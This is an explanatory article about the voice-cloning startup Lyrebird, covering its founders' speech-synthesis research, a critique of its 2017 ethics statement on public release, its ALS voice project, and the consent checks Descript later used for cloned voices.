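# Lyrebird: its founders, its 2017 ethics statement on voice cloning, and what became of both

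## Who founded Lyrebird, and what did they build?

Lyrebird was a Montreal startup that developed software for copying human voices. Alexandre de Brébisson, Jose Sotelo and Kundan Kumar launched it in April 2017 while they were doctoral students at Mila, a machine learning laboratory at the University of Montreal. They said their system could reproduce anyone's voice from one minute of recorded speech, and they posted a short ethics statement arguing that releasing the technology to everyone would protect people from impersonation. In September 2019 the company merged into Descript, a maker of audio and video editing software. Descript (2019) announced the merger together with Overdub, a feature that generates speech in the user's own voice from typed text.

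Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio. Voice cloning uses recordings of a particular person to make text-to-speech sound like them. A voice model is the trained system that generates the speech, or the part of it specific to one speaker. In 2017, according to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*, assistants such as Siri and Alexa still assembled their sentences from prerecorded words and phrases. Adding a voice therefore required another large set of recordings, which is why Lyrebird's claim to need only one minute of audio attracted so much attention.

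### The founders

All three were studying under Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher and Turing Award winner. Bengio and his colleague Aaron Courville also advised the company, according to *Recreate Any Voice Using One Minute of Sample Audio*, a post by NVIDIA, whose processors Lyrebird used.

Sotelo earned a degree in applied mathematics in his native Mexico, then moved to Montreal for graduate work in computer science, according to MUTEK's speaker biography, *Jose Sotelo*. Kumar came from the Indian Institutes of Technology. He settled on synthetic speech after a chance conversation with Bengio, according to the notes to a podcast interview, *Kundan Kumar Head of AI at Descript*. De Brébisson, who became chief executive, had attended the French engineering school CentraleSupélec and earned a master's in statistics and machine learning at Imperial College London, according to The Org,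 a directory of company staff.

The founders announced Lyrebird on 24 April 2017. The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice from just 1 minute* (2017) covered the announcement that day. Product Hunt's *Lyrebird* page shows that it finished first in the daily ranking on the site, where users vote on new products. That summer the founders went through Y Combinator, a Californian program that funds and coaches startups, with the company.

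After the merger, all three founders worked for Descript. Kumar led its AI work for five years and was still on its board in 2024, according to his profile on Y Combinator's *Lyrebird* page. De Brébisson joined as an AI researcher in June 2019, a few months before the public announcement, and his undated profile on The Org gives no end date. Sotelo was still publishing under Descript's name in May 2026, when he co-authored *PoDAR* (Luebs, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to represent sound so that speech generators learn from it faster. (This Kumar is Ishaan Kumar, not the Lyrebird founder.) On its research page, Descript credits the three with starting Lyrebird and adds that "the team has evolved" since.

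### Char2Wav: from letters to sound

The founders' research from early 2017 shows most clearly how their early technology worked. *Char2Wav* (Sotelo, Mehri and colleagues, 2017) presented a system that produced speech directly from text. Sotelo and Kumar co-wrote the paper, while de Brébisson is only thanked for comments in the acknowledgments.

Speech synthesis had usually involved two separate stages. A "frontend" converted text into linguistic features, such as phonemes and syllables, and a "backend" converted those features into sound. Building a frontend took expert knowledge of each language. Sotelo and colleagues wanted a neural network to learn the whole conversion from text to sound from examples, which would remove much of the work of adding a language.

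Their system has three parts. The encoder takes in the text as letters or phonemes. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence item by item while carrying a memory forward, and it runs over the text in both directions. For each letter, it produces a list of numbers that describes the letter in its context, so the "a" in "late" and the "a" in "lat" can get different descriptions.

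Next comes the decoder, which produces acoustic features: a compact description of the sound, one short frame at a time. Speech has many more frames than the text has letters, and nobody tells the network which frames belong to which letter. It has to learn that alignment, and it does so with a mechanism known as attention. At every step the decoder

- computes a weight for each letter, based on its own current state and on the weights from the step before;
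- multiplies each letter's description by its weight and adds up the results, which gives one blended description of the part of the text it is now pronouncing;
- generates the next frame of acoustic features from that blend and its state;
- updates its state and starts again.

Char2Wav computes the weights by position, with a method that the researcher Alex Graves had developed in 2013. At decoder step *i*, the weight on letter number *l* is

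φ(*i*, *l*) = Σₖ ρₖ · exp(−βₖ(κₖ − *l*)²)

The network lays several bell-shaped windows over the text and adds them together. For each window, κ sets where the centre falls, β sets how narrow the window is, and ρ sets how much it counts. If the text is "hello" and a single window is centred on the "e", with β and ρ both equal to 1, the "e" gets a weight of 1, the "h" and the first "l" get about 0.37 each, and the second "l" gets about 0.02. The network shifts the centre along the text as the sentence proceeds.

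The last part is the vocoder, which turns a compact description of sound into an audible waveform. A digital waveform is a long series of numbers called samples, usually at least 16,000 for each second of speech. Conventional vocoders rebuild the waveform with fixed signal-processing rules, and the voice can only be as good as those rules allow. Sotelo and colleagues instead used SampleRNN, a neural network that several of them, including Kumar and Sotelo, had published in December 2016. SampleRNN generates the waveform one sample at a time. Its layers run at different speeds, so the slow ones can track patterns as long as a word while the fast ones shape the wave from one sample to the next. Char2Wav feeds each frame of acoustic features into the top layer to control the output.

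Char2Wav describes the system's design but does not measure how well it worked. Sotelo and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish recordings and put samples online, but they wrote that they had no comprehensive quantitative results to report "at this time". The paper includes no listener ratings or error counts, which was not unusual for a short workshop paper.

### Why one minute could be enough

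Char2Wav as published also has no step for copying a new voice. De Brébisson described that part to Scientific American in general terms, saying that "different voices share a lot of information" and that once the system had learned several speakers, it could learn another much faster. This technique, called speaker adaptation, fits a system already trained on many voices to a new voice with little extra audio.

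Most of what a text-to-speech system has to learn does not depend on who is talking. It can learn from hours of other people's speech which sounds a spelling stands for, how one vowel glides into the next, and where the pitch tends to fall at the end of a sentence. It then only has to learn the new speaker's timbre, typical pitch, accent and pace, and a minute of talk, perhaps 150 words, contains a fair amount of evidence about each. Lyrebird's website described the result as a "unique key" that the software computed from the recording and then used to generate any sentence in that voice, according to dotdev's *Lyrebird*, a newsletter item from the launch.

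So the one-minute figure covered only the last step of a much longer training process, and was closer to a minimum than to a recommended amount. De Brébisson said that more data would still help, and that a minute captured "a lot of the voice 'DNA'", which is a weaker claim than saying it copied the voice. The figure became "a few minutes" in two later accounts, Descript's 2019 announcement and Sotelo's biography for MUTEK.

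NVIDIA reported that Lyrebird had trained its network on two speakers, a man and a woman, who each read ten hours of audiobooks. This is puzzling because the method relies on what many voices have in common, and two is very few. Perhaps the company had also trained on other speakers, as de Brébisson's remark about "several speakers' voices" suggests, or perhaps NVIDIA was describing an earlier model.

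### What the company claimed and what people heard

The launch demonstration consisted of synthetic clips of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, including a conversation among the three about Lyrebird. The company claimed that its system could generate 1,000 sentences in less than half a second, and that the speaker did not need to have said any of the words in the generated audio. It also said users would be able to choose an emotion for the speech. *Lyrebird can 'copy the voice of anyone' in a minute* (Tyson, 2017) listed anger, sympathy and stress as examples. De Brébisson said the method worked for any language and was much faster than WaveNet, the speech generator that Google's DeepMind had presented the year before.

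Lyrebird did not yet have a product. It planned an API, an interface through which other companies' programs could request speech, but had set no release date. Crowe (2017), in *Lyrebird AI Learns to Copy Voices in 1 Minute*, reported that about 6,000 people had signed up for early access within a week. Crowe also noted, for comparison, that VoCo, a voice-editing project at Adobe, needed at least 20 minutes of audio.

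The Next Web's reporter found the clips "pretty convincing". Crowe thought they sounded a little too robotic, but he advised readers to notice the different intonations in the Trump clips, which were the main public evidence for the claim about emotion. NVIDIA said in its post that the voices were "not completely believable" yet.

Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University with no connection to the company, told Scientific American that Lyrebird's synthetic voice had a buzzing noise and a faint robotic sheen. He also noticed that it lacked breaths and lip or mouth sounds, which he said people rely on in conversation because they carry meaning. He said these flaws made it possible to tell the clips from real speech, and he expected a convincing copy in real time to take a few more years.

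None of this amounts to a listening test, and all of these people knew they were hearing a machine. Someone who received such a clip over a bad phone line, with no warning, might have been fooled more easily. Still, it seems that in April 2017 Lyrebird could make a voice recognisable but could not yet convince an attentive listener that it was real.

### ObamaNet adds a face

By December 2017 the founders were also working on video. *ObamaNet* (Kumar, Sotelo and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that takes any text and produces a video of Barack Obama reading it aloud. The lead author, Rithesh Kumar, was a Lyrebird researcher but not a founder. All three founders are co-authors, along with Bengio. The team used 17 hours of video from 300 of Obama's weekly presidential addresses, which suited the purpose because he sits in the centre of the frame under steady conditions.

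The system chains three modules:

1. **Text to speech.** A Char2Wav model, which the team trained on the audio and transcripts of the addresses, turns the text into Obama's voice.
2. **Speech to mouth shape.** A recurrent network predicts from the audio how the mouth should look at each moment. For training, the team used standard software to mark 68 points on the face in every frame, kept the 20 around the mouth, and corrected for the position, tilt and size of the head. Those 20 points make 40 coordinates, but five combined values captured over 98% of the variation, so the network had little to predict.
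3. **Mouth shape to video.** An image network based on pix2pix, a general method for translating one picture into another, receives a frame of existing footage with the mouth area cut out and an outline of the new mouth drawn in. It fills in the gap.

Other researchers had made Obama's lips follow an audio track earlier that year. ObamaNet also generated the speech, so it needed only typed text. It used trainable neural networks throughout, while the earlier work had relied partly on conventional computer graphics.

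Kumar and colleagues wrote that they chose Obama because lip-sync researchers commonly used his videos for comparison, and that the approach would work for "anyone provided the data is available". Seventeen hours of steady, front-facing, transcribed footage existed for hardly anyone except presidents and newsreaders, so in practice this was a method for imitating public figures. The paper is short and technical and, like many machine learning papers of the time, does not discuss misuse. But its authors included the three people who had published an ethics statement about faked audio eight months earlier, and this paper described how to fake the picture as well.

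### MelGAN makes it fast

SampleRNN and WaveNet generate samples strictly in order, each one depending on those before it. This leaves most of the capacity of a graphics processor (GPU) unused, since a GPU can do thousands of calculations at once. Older signal-processing vocoders were fast but tended to leave audible artifacts. The Lyrebird team's *MelGAN* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), which all three founders co-wrote, described a vocoder that generates the whole waveform in parallel.

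Its input is a mel-spectrogram, a chart of a sound's energy in each frequency band over time. The chart has one column for every 256 audio samples, and the network expands it in four stages, by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2, to produce one value per sample. The team trained it as a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Three other networks, the discriminators, learn to distinguish real recordings from generated ones at full, half and quarter resolution, while the generator learns to produce audio that they classify as real. A second training objective pushes the generator to produce audio that triggers the same internal responses in the discriminators as the real recording.

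The results showed much greater speed but somewhat lower quality. Listeners rated audio that each system rebuilt from the mel-spectrograms of real recordings. WaveGlow, a large parallel model from other researchers, was the strongest competitor.

| System | Parameters (millions) | Samples per second on one GPU | Listener score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 24.7 | 78.7 | 4.05 |
| WaveGlow | 87.9 | 223,000 | 4.11 |
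| MelGAN | 4.26 | 2,500,000 | 3.61 |
| Real speech | – | – | 4.52 |

A common rate for speech audio is 22,050 samples per second. At that rate, MelGAN's 2.5 million samples per second comes to about 113 seconds of speech for every second of computing. The WaveNet that the team tested produced 78.7 samples per second, so it needed about 280 seconds to generate one second of speech. Even on one core of an ordinary processor, MelGAN generated speech more than twice as fast as a person would speak it.

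Kumar and colleagues called the quality "comparable" to that of the larger models, which is generous. The half-point gap to WaveGlow is much larger than the margins of error of about 0.06 points, and elsewhere in the paper they concede a slight loss of quality.

The same arithmetic can be applied to the 2017 launch claim of 1,000 sentences in half a second. If a sentence lasts three seconds, that is 50 minutes of audio, produced 6,000 times faster than speech. At MelGAN's speed, this would take more than 50 GPUs for the vocoder alone. Crowe reported that the figure assumed clusters of GPUs, and a simpler vocoder would have needed fewer, so the claim is not absurd. But it describes the total output of a cluster, which gives little idea of what one customer would get from one computer.

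The MelGAN vocoder also worked on speakers whose recordings were not in its training data, so cloning a new voice did not require a new vocoder. The team published the code under Descript's name, and anyone could download it. The code was only the last stage of a text-to-speech system, however, and could not copy a voice by itself.

By 2026 Descript's researchers had developed a newer method that needed far less than the earlier minute of audio. *The research behind Descript's seamless video edits*, by Vaidya, Bendel and colleagues, describes a speech model that uses about five seconds of the surrounding recording to generate new words in the same voice, with no training on the individual speaker.

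## What did the ethics statement say, and how good was its argument?

Lyrebird's ethics statement was about 160 words long, in three paragraphs on its website. In it, the founders explained why they planned to offer voice cloning to the public even though they could see how people might misuse it. Crowe reprinted the whole text a week after the launch.

They began by claiming that Lyrebird was the first company to copy voices so accurately from so little audio, and accepted that this raised "important societal issues". The claim to be first was plausible, at least for the amount of audio, since Adobe's VoCo needed 20 minutes and was still a prototype.

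The second paragraph describes the threat. Societies, and courts in particular, treat voice recordings as strong evidence, and the founders wrote that their technology "questions the validity of such evidence" because it makes recordings easy to manipulate. They were frank about the possible results even in launch week, writing that someone could mislead diplomats, commit fraud, or cause any other problem that comes from "stealing the identity of someone else".

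The third paragraph gives the remedy. The founders wanted "to ensure that there will be no such risks" by making the technology "available to anyone". They hoped everyone would soon know that a voice can be copied, and they wanted to draw attention to how little a recording might prove in the near future.

By "anyone", Lyrebird meant anyone who could use a commercial service, and it was not promising to publish the software itself. De Brébisson told TechCrunch that anybody with an internet connection would be able to use the API, and that Lyrebird was not selling the technology to one particular company or government (Lomas, 2017, *Lyrebird is a voice mimic for the fake news era*). The first samples would be free, and developers would then pay by the number of sentences they requested.

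### What the founders left out

The statement does not mention getting people's consent before copying their voices, whereas Descript later required verbal consent from the voice's owner. It sets no limits on what customers may do with a copied voice. It does not explain how anyone could tell a copy from a real recording, or what victims could do if they discovered a copy of their voice, such as having the voice model deleted or finding out who had made it.

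These gaps are surprising because a company that sells speech through an API is well placed to fill them. Every request passes through its computers, so it can keep records, turn customers away and mark the audio it produces. A developer who publishes code gives up most of that control.

Other researchers were already working on detection. MIT Technology Review's *Real or Fake?*, which appeared about a week after Lyrebird's launch, suggested that spotting fake audio and video might become increasingly important. It quoted Justus Thies, who had helped create Face2Face, a program that alters a person's expressions in a video to match those of someone in front of a camera. Thies had since started a project on detecting manipulated video and said the early results looked promising.

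### The argument in steps

The founders never set out their reasoning formally. Their statement and their interviews together give roughly this argument:

1. Voice cloning will soon exist whatever Lyrebird does.
2. If Lyrebird releases it to everyone, people will learn that voices can be copied.
3. People who know this are harder to fool with fake audio.
4. Therefore, releasing it to everyone reduces the harm.

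The April 2017 statement makes the awareness argument, but it does not claim that voice cloning was coming anyway. The founders added that claim when reporters questioned them. They needed it because otherwise the obvious way to avoid the harm would have been not to build the software.

### Would someone else have built it?

De Brébisson told The Verge that if Lyrebird did not do it, "it's going to be someone else" (The Verge Today, *Lyrebird claims it can recreate any voice using just one minute*). He also told TechCrunch that other developers might have bad intentions and hide the technology from part of the population. ETF Trends reported that Sotelo also thought that technology was "not possible to stop".

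They had good support for this. Steve Weber, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in KQED's *Coming Soon* that if Lyrebird did not perfect the technology, someone else soon would. He was also "confident" that governments were working on it. WhatsYourTech.ca listed Google, Adobe, Baidu and Intel among the companies developing lifelike synthetic voices.

In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron explained why such technology, in which they include all highly realistic digital forgeries of video or audio, is hard to contain. A dangerous technology spreads slowly if it depends on something scarce and physical, such as plutonium, but deep fakes depend mostly on knowledge, and the academics and businesses who have it often want to share it. They concluded that the ability to make deep fakes would spread quickly "no matter what efforts are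 made to safeguard it".

So the first premise seems sound, though it justifies less than the founders wanted. De Brébisson argued that publishing the technology was better than not publishing it at all, but there were options in between. Lyrebird could have published its research and demonstrations while letting customers clone only their own voices. A competitor's plan to sell an unrestricted tool would not have forced Lyrebird to do the same.

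The premise also fits awkwardly with the claim to be first. If Lyrebird was ahead of everyone else, an unrestricted release would have made the technology available sooner and given the public less time to prepare. It's hard to say how much sooner, but going by Weber's remarks, it might not have been long.

### Would release inform people?

De Brébisson's worry about secrecy is probably the best part of his case. A forged recording is most convincing to people who don't know such forgeries are possible. If Weber was right about governments, some may have been close to being able to exploit that ignorance, and publicity would have made doing so harder.

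But Lyrebird could create publicity without releasing a tool. At launch, when nobody outside the company could yet use it to copy a voice, Lyrebird offered only its clips of Trump, Obama and Clinton. De Brébisson told Lomas that the web page received 100,000 visits in one day and that visitors played a million samples. To justify a general release as a way to raise awareness, the founders needed to explain what people would learn from using the tool that they could not learn from hearing about it.

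The Next Web's *I trained an AI to copy my voice and it scared me* (2018) suggests a possible answer. Its reporter had covered several voice synthesis companies over the previous year, when they had nothing but prepared samples to play. Hearing a copy of one's own voice made a much stronger impression, and the reporter called the results "spooky". Still, a tool that copied only the user's own voice would have been enough for this lesson.

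Deirdre Mulligan, who directed Berkeley's Center for Law and Technology, doubted that openness would achieve much. She told KQED that people often think of transparency as "some magic pixie dust", as if a company is open about what it is doing and "therefore somehow" the public becomes knowledgeable. The founders hoped that everyone would soon be aware of the technology, but they planned to achieve this through a website, an API and press coverage. People who did not follow technology news could easily have missed all three.

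### Would informed people be harder to fool?

Mulligan also objected that people might not be able to do anything with the knowledge. She said companies assume that an informed public will protect itself, and asked, "What kind of self-help are you going to do?"

The founders replied mainly by comparing voice recordings to photographs. Sotelo told KQED that anyone who saw a picture of him standing on the moon would probably think it was fake, because they know image-editing software exists. De Brébisson made the same comparison with Photoshop in several interviews.

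The moon picture is a poor test, though, because people would doubt it even if they had never heard of image editing. They know a graduate student is unlikely to have gone there. A fake picture of Sotelo in a Montreal café would be a better test, and most people would accept it without question. Someone who clones a voice to commit fraud will usually want a similarly plausible fake, such as a son saying he has had a car accident or a manager asking for an invoice to be paid today, so that nothing in the message itself warns the listener.

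De Brébisson conceded part of this to The Verge, accepting that people still fall for convincing fakes in the right context even though Photoshop is well known. The Verge Today commented that the same would surely be true of synthetic voices, and called Lyrebird's proposed solution "far from adequate".

Chesney and Citron describe a 2018 case that supports this. Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, appeared in a video tearing up a shooting target. Somebody altered an image from it to show her tearing up the US Constitution, and the fake went viral. Conditions for catching it were unusually good because the original was easy to find, journalists were paying close attention, and the fake was poorly made. Many people still believed it, decades after image-editing software had become common.

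The security technologist Bruce Schneier was more worried about live calls than recordings. Schneier (2017), in *Forging Voice*, asked readers to imagine an attacker on the telephone who could impersonate someone the victim knows. "I don't think we're ready for this," he wrote, because we use people's voices to authenticate them all the time. This is a serious problem for the third premise, because a caller expects an immediate answer, so the listener can't wait and check the call later as they could a recording. Knowing that voice cloning exists also doesn't tell the listener whether a particular call is fake, and few people want to verify a relative's identity on every call.

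Banks and other organisations can also use software to verify a customer's voice, and The Verge noted that synthetic voices could already trick such systems. Public awareness does not make the software better at recognising a copy. It could persuade the organisations to stop using the software, but the customers who bear the risk would not make that decision.

Commenters on Schneier's post offered some answers to Mulligan's question. One recalled the film *Terminator 2*, in which a character exposes an impostor on the phone by asking about a dog and getting its name wrong on purpose. Another pointed out that pet names are easy to find on Facebook. A third, Clive Robinson, compared voice cloning to the fax machine. Banks at first treated faxes like posted documents, he said, but became careful after one or two frauds. He expected people to adapt to copied voices in the same way, by checking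 through other channels.

Robinson's example probably supports the founders better than Photoshop does, because it involves people changing what they do and not just what they believe. But in his account the banks learned from being defrauded, whereas the founders hoped people would learn before they were defrauded.

### What about genuine recordings?

The statement's main example was courts, and the founders were right to be concerned about them. Mazzella, in *Voice Mimicking Technology Makes Fabricating Evidence Easy* (2018), explains how easily a recording can be admitted as evidence in the United States. In *U.S. v. Mendiola*, a federal appeals court held that a witness who knows the speaker's voice can authenticate a recording by listening to it. A good copy of the voice passes that test almost by definition. Mazzella imagines a witness who takes 60 seconds of someone's speech from a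 social media video or an answering machine and uses it to fabricate a telephone conversation with them.

Even after a court admits a recording, the other side can still dispute what it proves in front of the jury. Timo Baumann, the speech researcher who assessed the launch clips, thought experts could probably still detect tampering. "I'm not saying that everybody will check," he told Scientific American. Mazzella was particularly concerned about judges and jurors who did not know the technology existed. The awareness argument is strong on that point, since a lawyer who has heard of voice cloning is more likely to ask for an expert.

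But awareness also makes people doubt real recordings. Suppose a court hears 100 recordings, 10 of them fake, and learning about voice cloning makes jurors suspicious enough to reject half. If they cannot tell real from fake, they will reject 5 fakes and 45 genuine recordings. To do better, they need a way to tell the difference, so it matters a great deal that the statement did not mention detection.

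Dishonest people can take advantage of this doubt. Once everybody knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can more easily claim that it is fake, an effect Chesney and Citron call the "liar's dividend". The idea was around in 2017, when the commenter on Schneier's post who pointed out the problem with pet names also listed "plausible deniability" as a use for Lyrebird's software. The commenter's example was a man who says the murder plot on the tape was only his laptop reading a satirical article aloud.

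Sotelo acknowledged this drawback. He told KQED that being unable to trust audio was "not a really comforting solution", but that he and his co-founders believed it was "basically the only solution available". But in the statement itself, the founders treated the public's loss of trust in recordings purely as protection.

### Less harm, or none?

Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite establish that release reduces harm. Release may make each attempt at deception less likely to succeed, but it also gives the tool to more people who might make an attempt. If release triples the number of attempts, the success rate has to fall by more than two thirds for total harm to go down, assuming each successful attempt does the same damage. The founders gave no estimate of either effect, and in 2017 they would have had very little to base one on.

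If the first premise is true, some of those extra attempts would have happened anyway with another company's software. That helps the founders' case, but only to the extent that the other software would have been just as cheap, easy to use and unrestricted.

Even on favourable assumptions, the argument supports only a claim of less harm, which is far weaker than "no such risks". To eliminate the risks, everyone would have to learn about voice cloning, remember it during a stressful call, and have a reliable way to check who was speaking. Schneier told Scientific American that there was currently no way to prevent people from using the technology to make fraudulent audio, and that the risk of encountering it was "the new reality".

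Perhaps the founders did not mean the phrase literally. They wrote that they *wanted* to ensure it, and in the next sentence they expressed only hope. The statement's English is also a little awkward throughout. Sotelo was more careful when he told KQED that going public could "really mitigate the problems". The argument can support that claim if the effect on awareness is large enough.

De Brébisson also told TechCrunch that the technology's benefits outweighed its harms, a defence that did not depend on awareness. He compared it to a hammer, which people can use to build or to break. Sotelo suggested that it could restore the voices of cancer patients who can no longer speak. Large enough benefits could justify releasing the technology even if it causes some harm. The founders left this argument out of the ethics statement, where it would have been more convincing than a promise of no risks.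 But helping these patients does not require an unrestricted tool, because they can give a company permission to copy their voices, even from old recordings.

### How the argument changed

The original text seems to have lasted through the summer, as WhatsYourTech.ca was still quoting it in an article apparently from September 2017. By January 2018 the company still intended to make the technology available to anyone, but said it was now "introducing it incrementally so that society can adapt to it", according to a passage The Next Web quoted. It aimed to benefit from the positive uses "while preventing potentially negative applications".

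This is a better argument because it gives the company a reason to release early and slowly, since people can get used to voice cloning while the copies are still flawed and the product is limited. It also makes preventing misuse part of the plan, whereas the 2017 statement relied on the public to become suspicious. By then, users had to train the system by reading sentences from the screen, so they could not simply upload a recording of someone else.

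Lyrebird had also begun offering to check whether audio that people sent in was authentic, which partly filled the gap on detection. The service would have been most useful to a journalist or lawyer who had a suspicious file and time to wait for an answer, and of little use to someone in the middle of a phone call.

In about 2019, The Sociable's *Deepfake creators and destroyers are chasing the same tail* quoted a later version of the ethics page, which included the argument that the founders had previously made in interviews. The argument was that if Lyrebird decided not to release the technology, others would develop it, "and who knows if their intentions would be as sincere ...". The Sociable complained that such companies were setting themselves up as "moral guardians of society".

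However, the appeal to sincerity fits the new approach better than the old one. A developer's good intentions can protect people if the developer controls who uses the tool and whose voices they can copy. Under the 2017 plan to make the tool available to anyone, customers' intentions would have mattered more, and Lyrebird had not said how it would find them out.

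## How did Lyrebird and Descript limit whose voice could be cloned?

Lyrebird's first product was narrower than its launch promise. In April 2017 the company's slogan on Product Hunt was "Copy the voice of anyone". When it released a public beta on 7 September, it invited people to "Create your own digital voice". But a third listing in January 2018 used the April slogan again.

### The 2017 beta

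Users of the beta read 30 sentences aloud into a microphone, about a minute of speech in all. Lyrebird then built a voice model that could speak any text the user typed. Its public app did not accept existing recordings, so a user could not simply give it a clip of Kim Jong-un, an example used by a reporter for The Next Web who tried the app in January 2018.

This rule stopped people who had only a recording of somebody else, but it did not establish who was reading the sentences. The reporter cloned only their own voice and described no attempt to get around the rule, so it's hard to say how well it would have prevented one.

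The design may have had a technical reason as well as an ethical one. A text-to-speech system learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and a user who reads from the screen supplies both. An uploaded clip would have needed transcribing and probably some cleaning.

Lyrebird also said it could make a high-quality digital voice of any person if the customer had that person's permission. The Next Web could not tell how the company would verify the permission, or whether it would accept existing recordings. Unlike the free tool, which had a technical limit, the custom service seems to have relied on a promise that permission had been given.

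By April 2018 Lyrebird had added consent to its ethical commitments as well. Griffith (2018), in *A voice that rings true*, quoted what the company told users about their digital voice: "no one can use it without your explicit consent". Lyrebird still said it was making the technology available to anyone, but "anyone" now meant only its customers. A year earlier, the founders had also used the word for the people whose voices the software could copy.

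### Project Revoice

That same month, Lyrebird showed that it could clone a voice without asking the speaker to read anything. Project Revoice was a plan to preserve the voices of people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), or motor neurone disease, which usually takes away speech. The ALS Association (2018) announced it on 12 April. Oskar Westerdal and René Schultz had the idea and spent a year developing it with the association, Lyrebird and the Sydney company Finch.

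The first person to receive a voice was Pat Quinn, who co-founded the Ice Bucket Challenge, a fundraising campaign in which people poured iced water over themselves. Quinn had never recorded his voice for this purpose, a practice known as voice banking, before he lost his speech. The team instead built the voice model from footage of the many interviews he had given about the campaign. They then connected it to an eye-tracking device so he could choose words with his eyes and hear them in his own voice.

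Quinn said he had disliked his old computer voice so much that he often avoided conversations. In *Man behind Ice Bucket Challenge gets his voice back*, his father told CBS News that the family could now almost have a conversation with him while watching a game.

Project Revoice asked everyone else for two to three hours of high-quality recordings, more than a hundred times the minute that Lyrebird had advertised. Westerdal said the technology was "100% dependent" on consistent, high-quality material, and the ALS Association described the public version on Lyrebird's website as a lower-quality demo. Two to three hours was still less than other voice banking services usually required. Their users recorded for five to seven hours and paid between $100 and $4,500, according to MND NSW's *New voice banking initiative announced by Project Revoice*.

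Quinn took part willingly, so the project did not break Lyrebird's rule about consent. But the beta had combined the owner's permission with a new recording of the owner reading sentences, and the project separated them. The software could work without either, so Lyrebird could have let customers upload interviews with other people, but it chose not to.

### Did the free service arrive?

The partners hoped to offer the Revoice application free to everyone with ALS by the end of 2018. MND NSW said voice banking would start in the middle of that year and cloning at the end. In May, CBS News reported that money from the Ice Bucket Challenge was already making the technology free for patients who wanted to record their voices.

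The service seems never to have arrived in the form they had promised. In 2019 *Helping the Vocally Impaired Speak in Their Own Voice*, a column in the trade magazine Speech Technology, did list Lyrebird among the companies that offered voice banking. But Lyrebird's voices were available only on its website, and they were the only ones in the comparison that did not work with speech devices and eye-tracking software from the suppliers PRC and Tobii Dynavox. That is a serious limitation for someone who can no longer speak or type by hand.

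Then Lyrebird merged into Descript, and its website began redirecting visitors there. Dementia Researcher's *The ALS Associaton* reproduces a later description of Project Revoice that mentions no free application. It tells patients that several technologies are available and advises them to consult an expert. Some regional branches of the ALS Association later funded voice banking through a different company, Acapela. This evidence suggests that the project ended, though none of these sources states it.

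Other companies have since adopted the method that worked for Quinn. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, runs a programme for people who are losing their speech and accepts whatever recordings they already have. Volunteers clean up the audio before the company clones the voice.

### Descript buys Lyrebird

Descript announced the merger on 18 September 2019. Its software transcribes a recording and lets the user edit the audio by editing the transcript. At the time, users could delete audio by deleting text, but they could not add audio by typing new text. Andrew Mason, Descript's chief executive and the founder of the discount site Groupon, wrote in the announcement that his team had noticed this "Lyrebird-shaped hole" in the product as soon as they saw the startup's work.

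The companies did not disclose the terms of the merger. *Descript Acquires Lyrebird and Lands $15 Million in Funding*, a report on the trade site Voicebot, gives some idea of their relative size. Lyrebird raised $120,000 through Y Combinator in 2017 at a valuation of $1.71 million, and Descript raised $5 million that December at a valuation of $25 million. With the merger, Descript announced another $15 million from the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Redpoint.

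The first joint product was Overdub, which Descript released to selected users in a closed beta. A podcaster who had misstated a figure could type the right one, and Overdub would generate it in the podcaster's voice. Mason admitted that people would feel both wonder and dread when they first tried it, but assured them that "you can only use Overdub on your own voice". A summary now above the announcement calls this "a deliberate limit rather than a technical one", which fits what happened with Quinn.

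The limit probably did little harm to Descript's business, because podcasters mostly want to correct their own mistakes. Lyrebird had planned to sell synthetic speech to any developer who wanted it, and a ban on cloning other people's voices would have ruled out many of those possible customers.

### How the consent check worked

Mason credited the Lyrebird team with the consent check, the step that made the limit more than a line in the terms of use. In outline it worked like this:

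1. The software generated random sentences and displayed them.
2. The user recorded themselves reading the sentences aloud.
3. Descript trained the voice model on that recording.

The random sentences stopped people from using existing recordings. Even hundreds of hours of a politician's speeches online are very unlikely to include a set of sentences that a computer has just made up. The third step was just as important because the reading was also the training material. The model therefore copied the voice of whoever had read the sentences, and Descript did not have to compare two voices to check that they belonged to the same person.

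The check also requires confirming that the user read the right words. Proof News reported in June 2024, in *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, that Descript did this by automatically transcribing the recording and comparing the words with the script.

If everything matches, Descript knows that it has received audio of those words, made after the software chose them. It does not know the speaker's name, and it cannot tell from the words alone whether a person spoke them or a machine generated them. It also does not know the circumstances of the recording. Somebody might read a page of odd sentences as a favour, or under pressure, without understanding what they were for. The check happens only once, so it does not restrict what people later make the voice say.

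### From random sentences to a fixed statement

Descript has changed the check several times since. In an older training manual, Descript asked users to start by recording a consent statement, in which they identified themselves as the owner of the voice and acknowledged that the account holder, and anyone given access to the account, would be able to generate speech in it. They then read at least ten minutes of a training script, and preferably thirty.

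Descript later let users avoid reading aloud for ten minutes. Diao (2025) announced in *Overdub* that they could instead upload existing audio of themselves and read only a brief "Voice ID statement". The page is dated April 2025 but seems to be older, because it describes a vocabulary limit on free accounts as new when Proof News had already reported it in 2024.

The shortcut removed the most useful property of the original design. When the training audio and the spoken statement are separate recordings, they can come from different people, so someone has to check that they don't. Descript's *Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a check of this kind. The company makes voiceprints (measurements that identify a speaker) from both the consent statement and the recording the user is editing. It uses them to authenticate people and prevent fraud, and keeps them for up to three years after the user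 last opens the account. The policy gives no error rate for the comparison.

Descript now calls the feature AI Speaker, although one of its marketing pages still uses the name Overdub. A user can create a voice from as little as 30 seconds of audio, according to Descript's *AI Speakers overview*. Users now read a set text instead of random sentences. Descript's *Create a custom voice clone* prints it in full. The text begins "I want Descript to create an artificial version of my voice" and continues with a few lines about the Earth, its oceans and its forests. Users have to read it in English, whatever language the voice will speak.

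A fixed text is less secure because everyone knows the words in advance, but it's better evidence of consent because a person who says them aloud will almost certainly notice what they are agreeing to. The older statement was clearer in one respect, because it warned that other people might use the voice. The current text has the speaker refer to a voice "that I can use", even when the customer is someone else.

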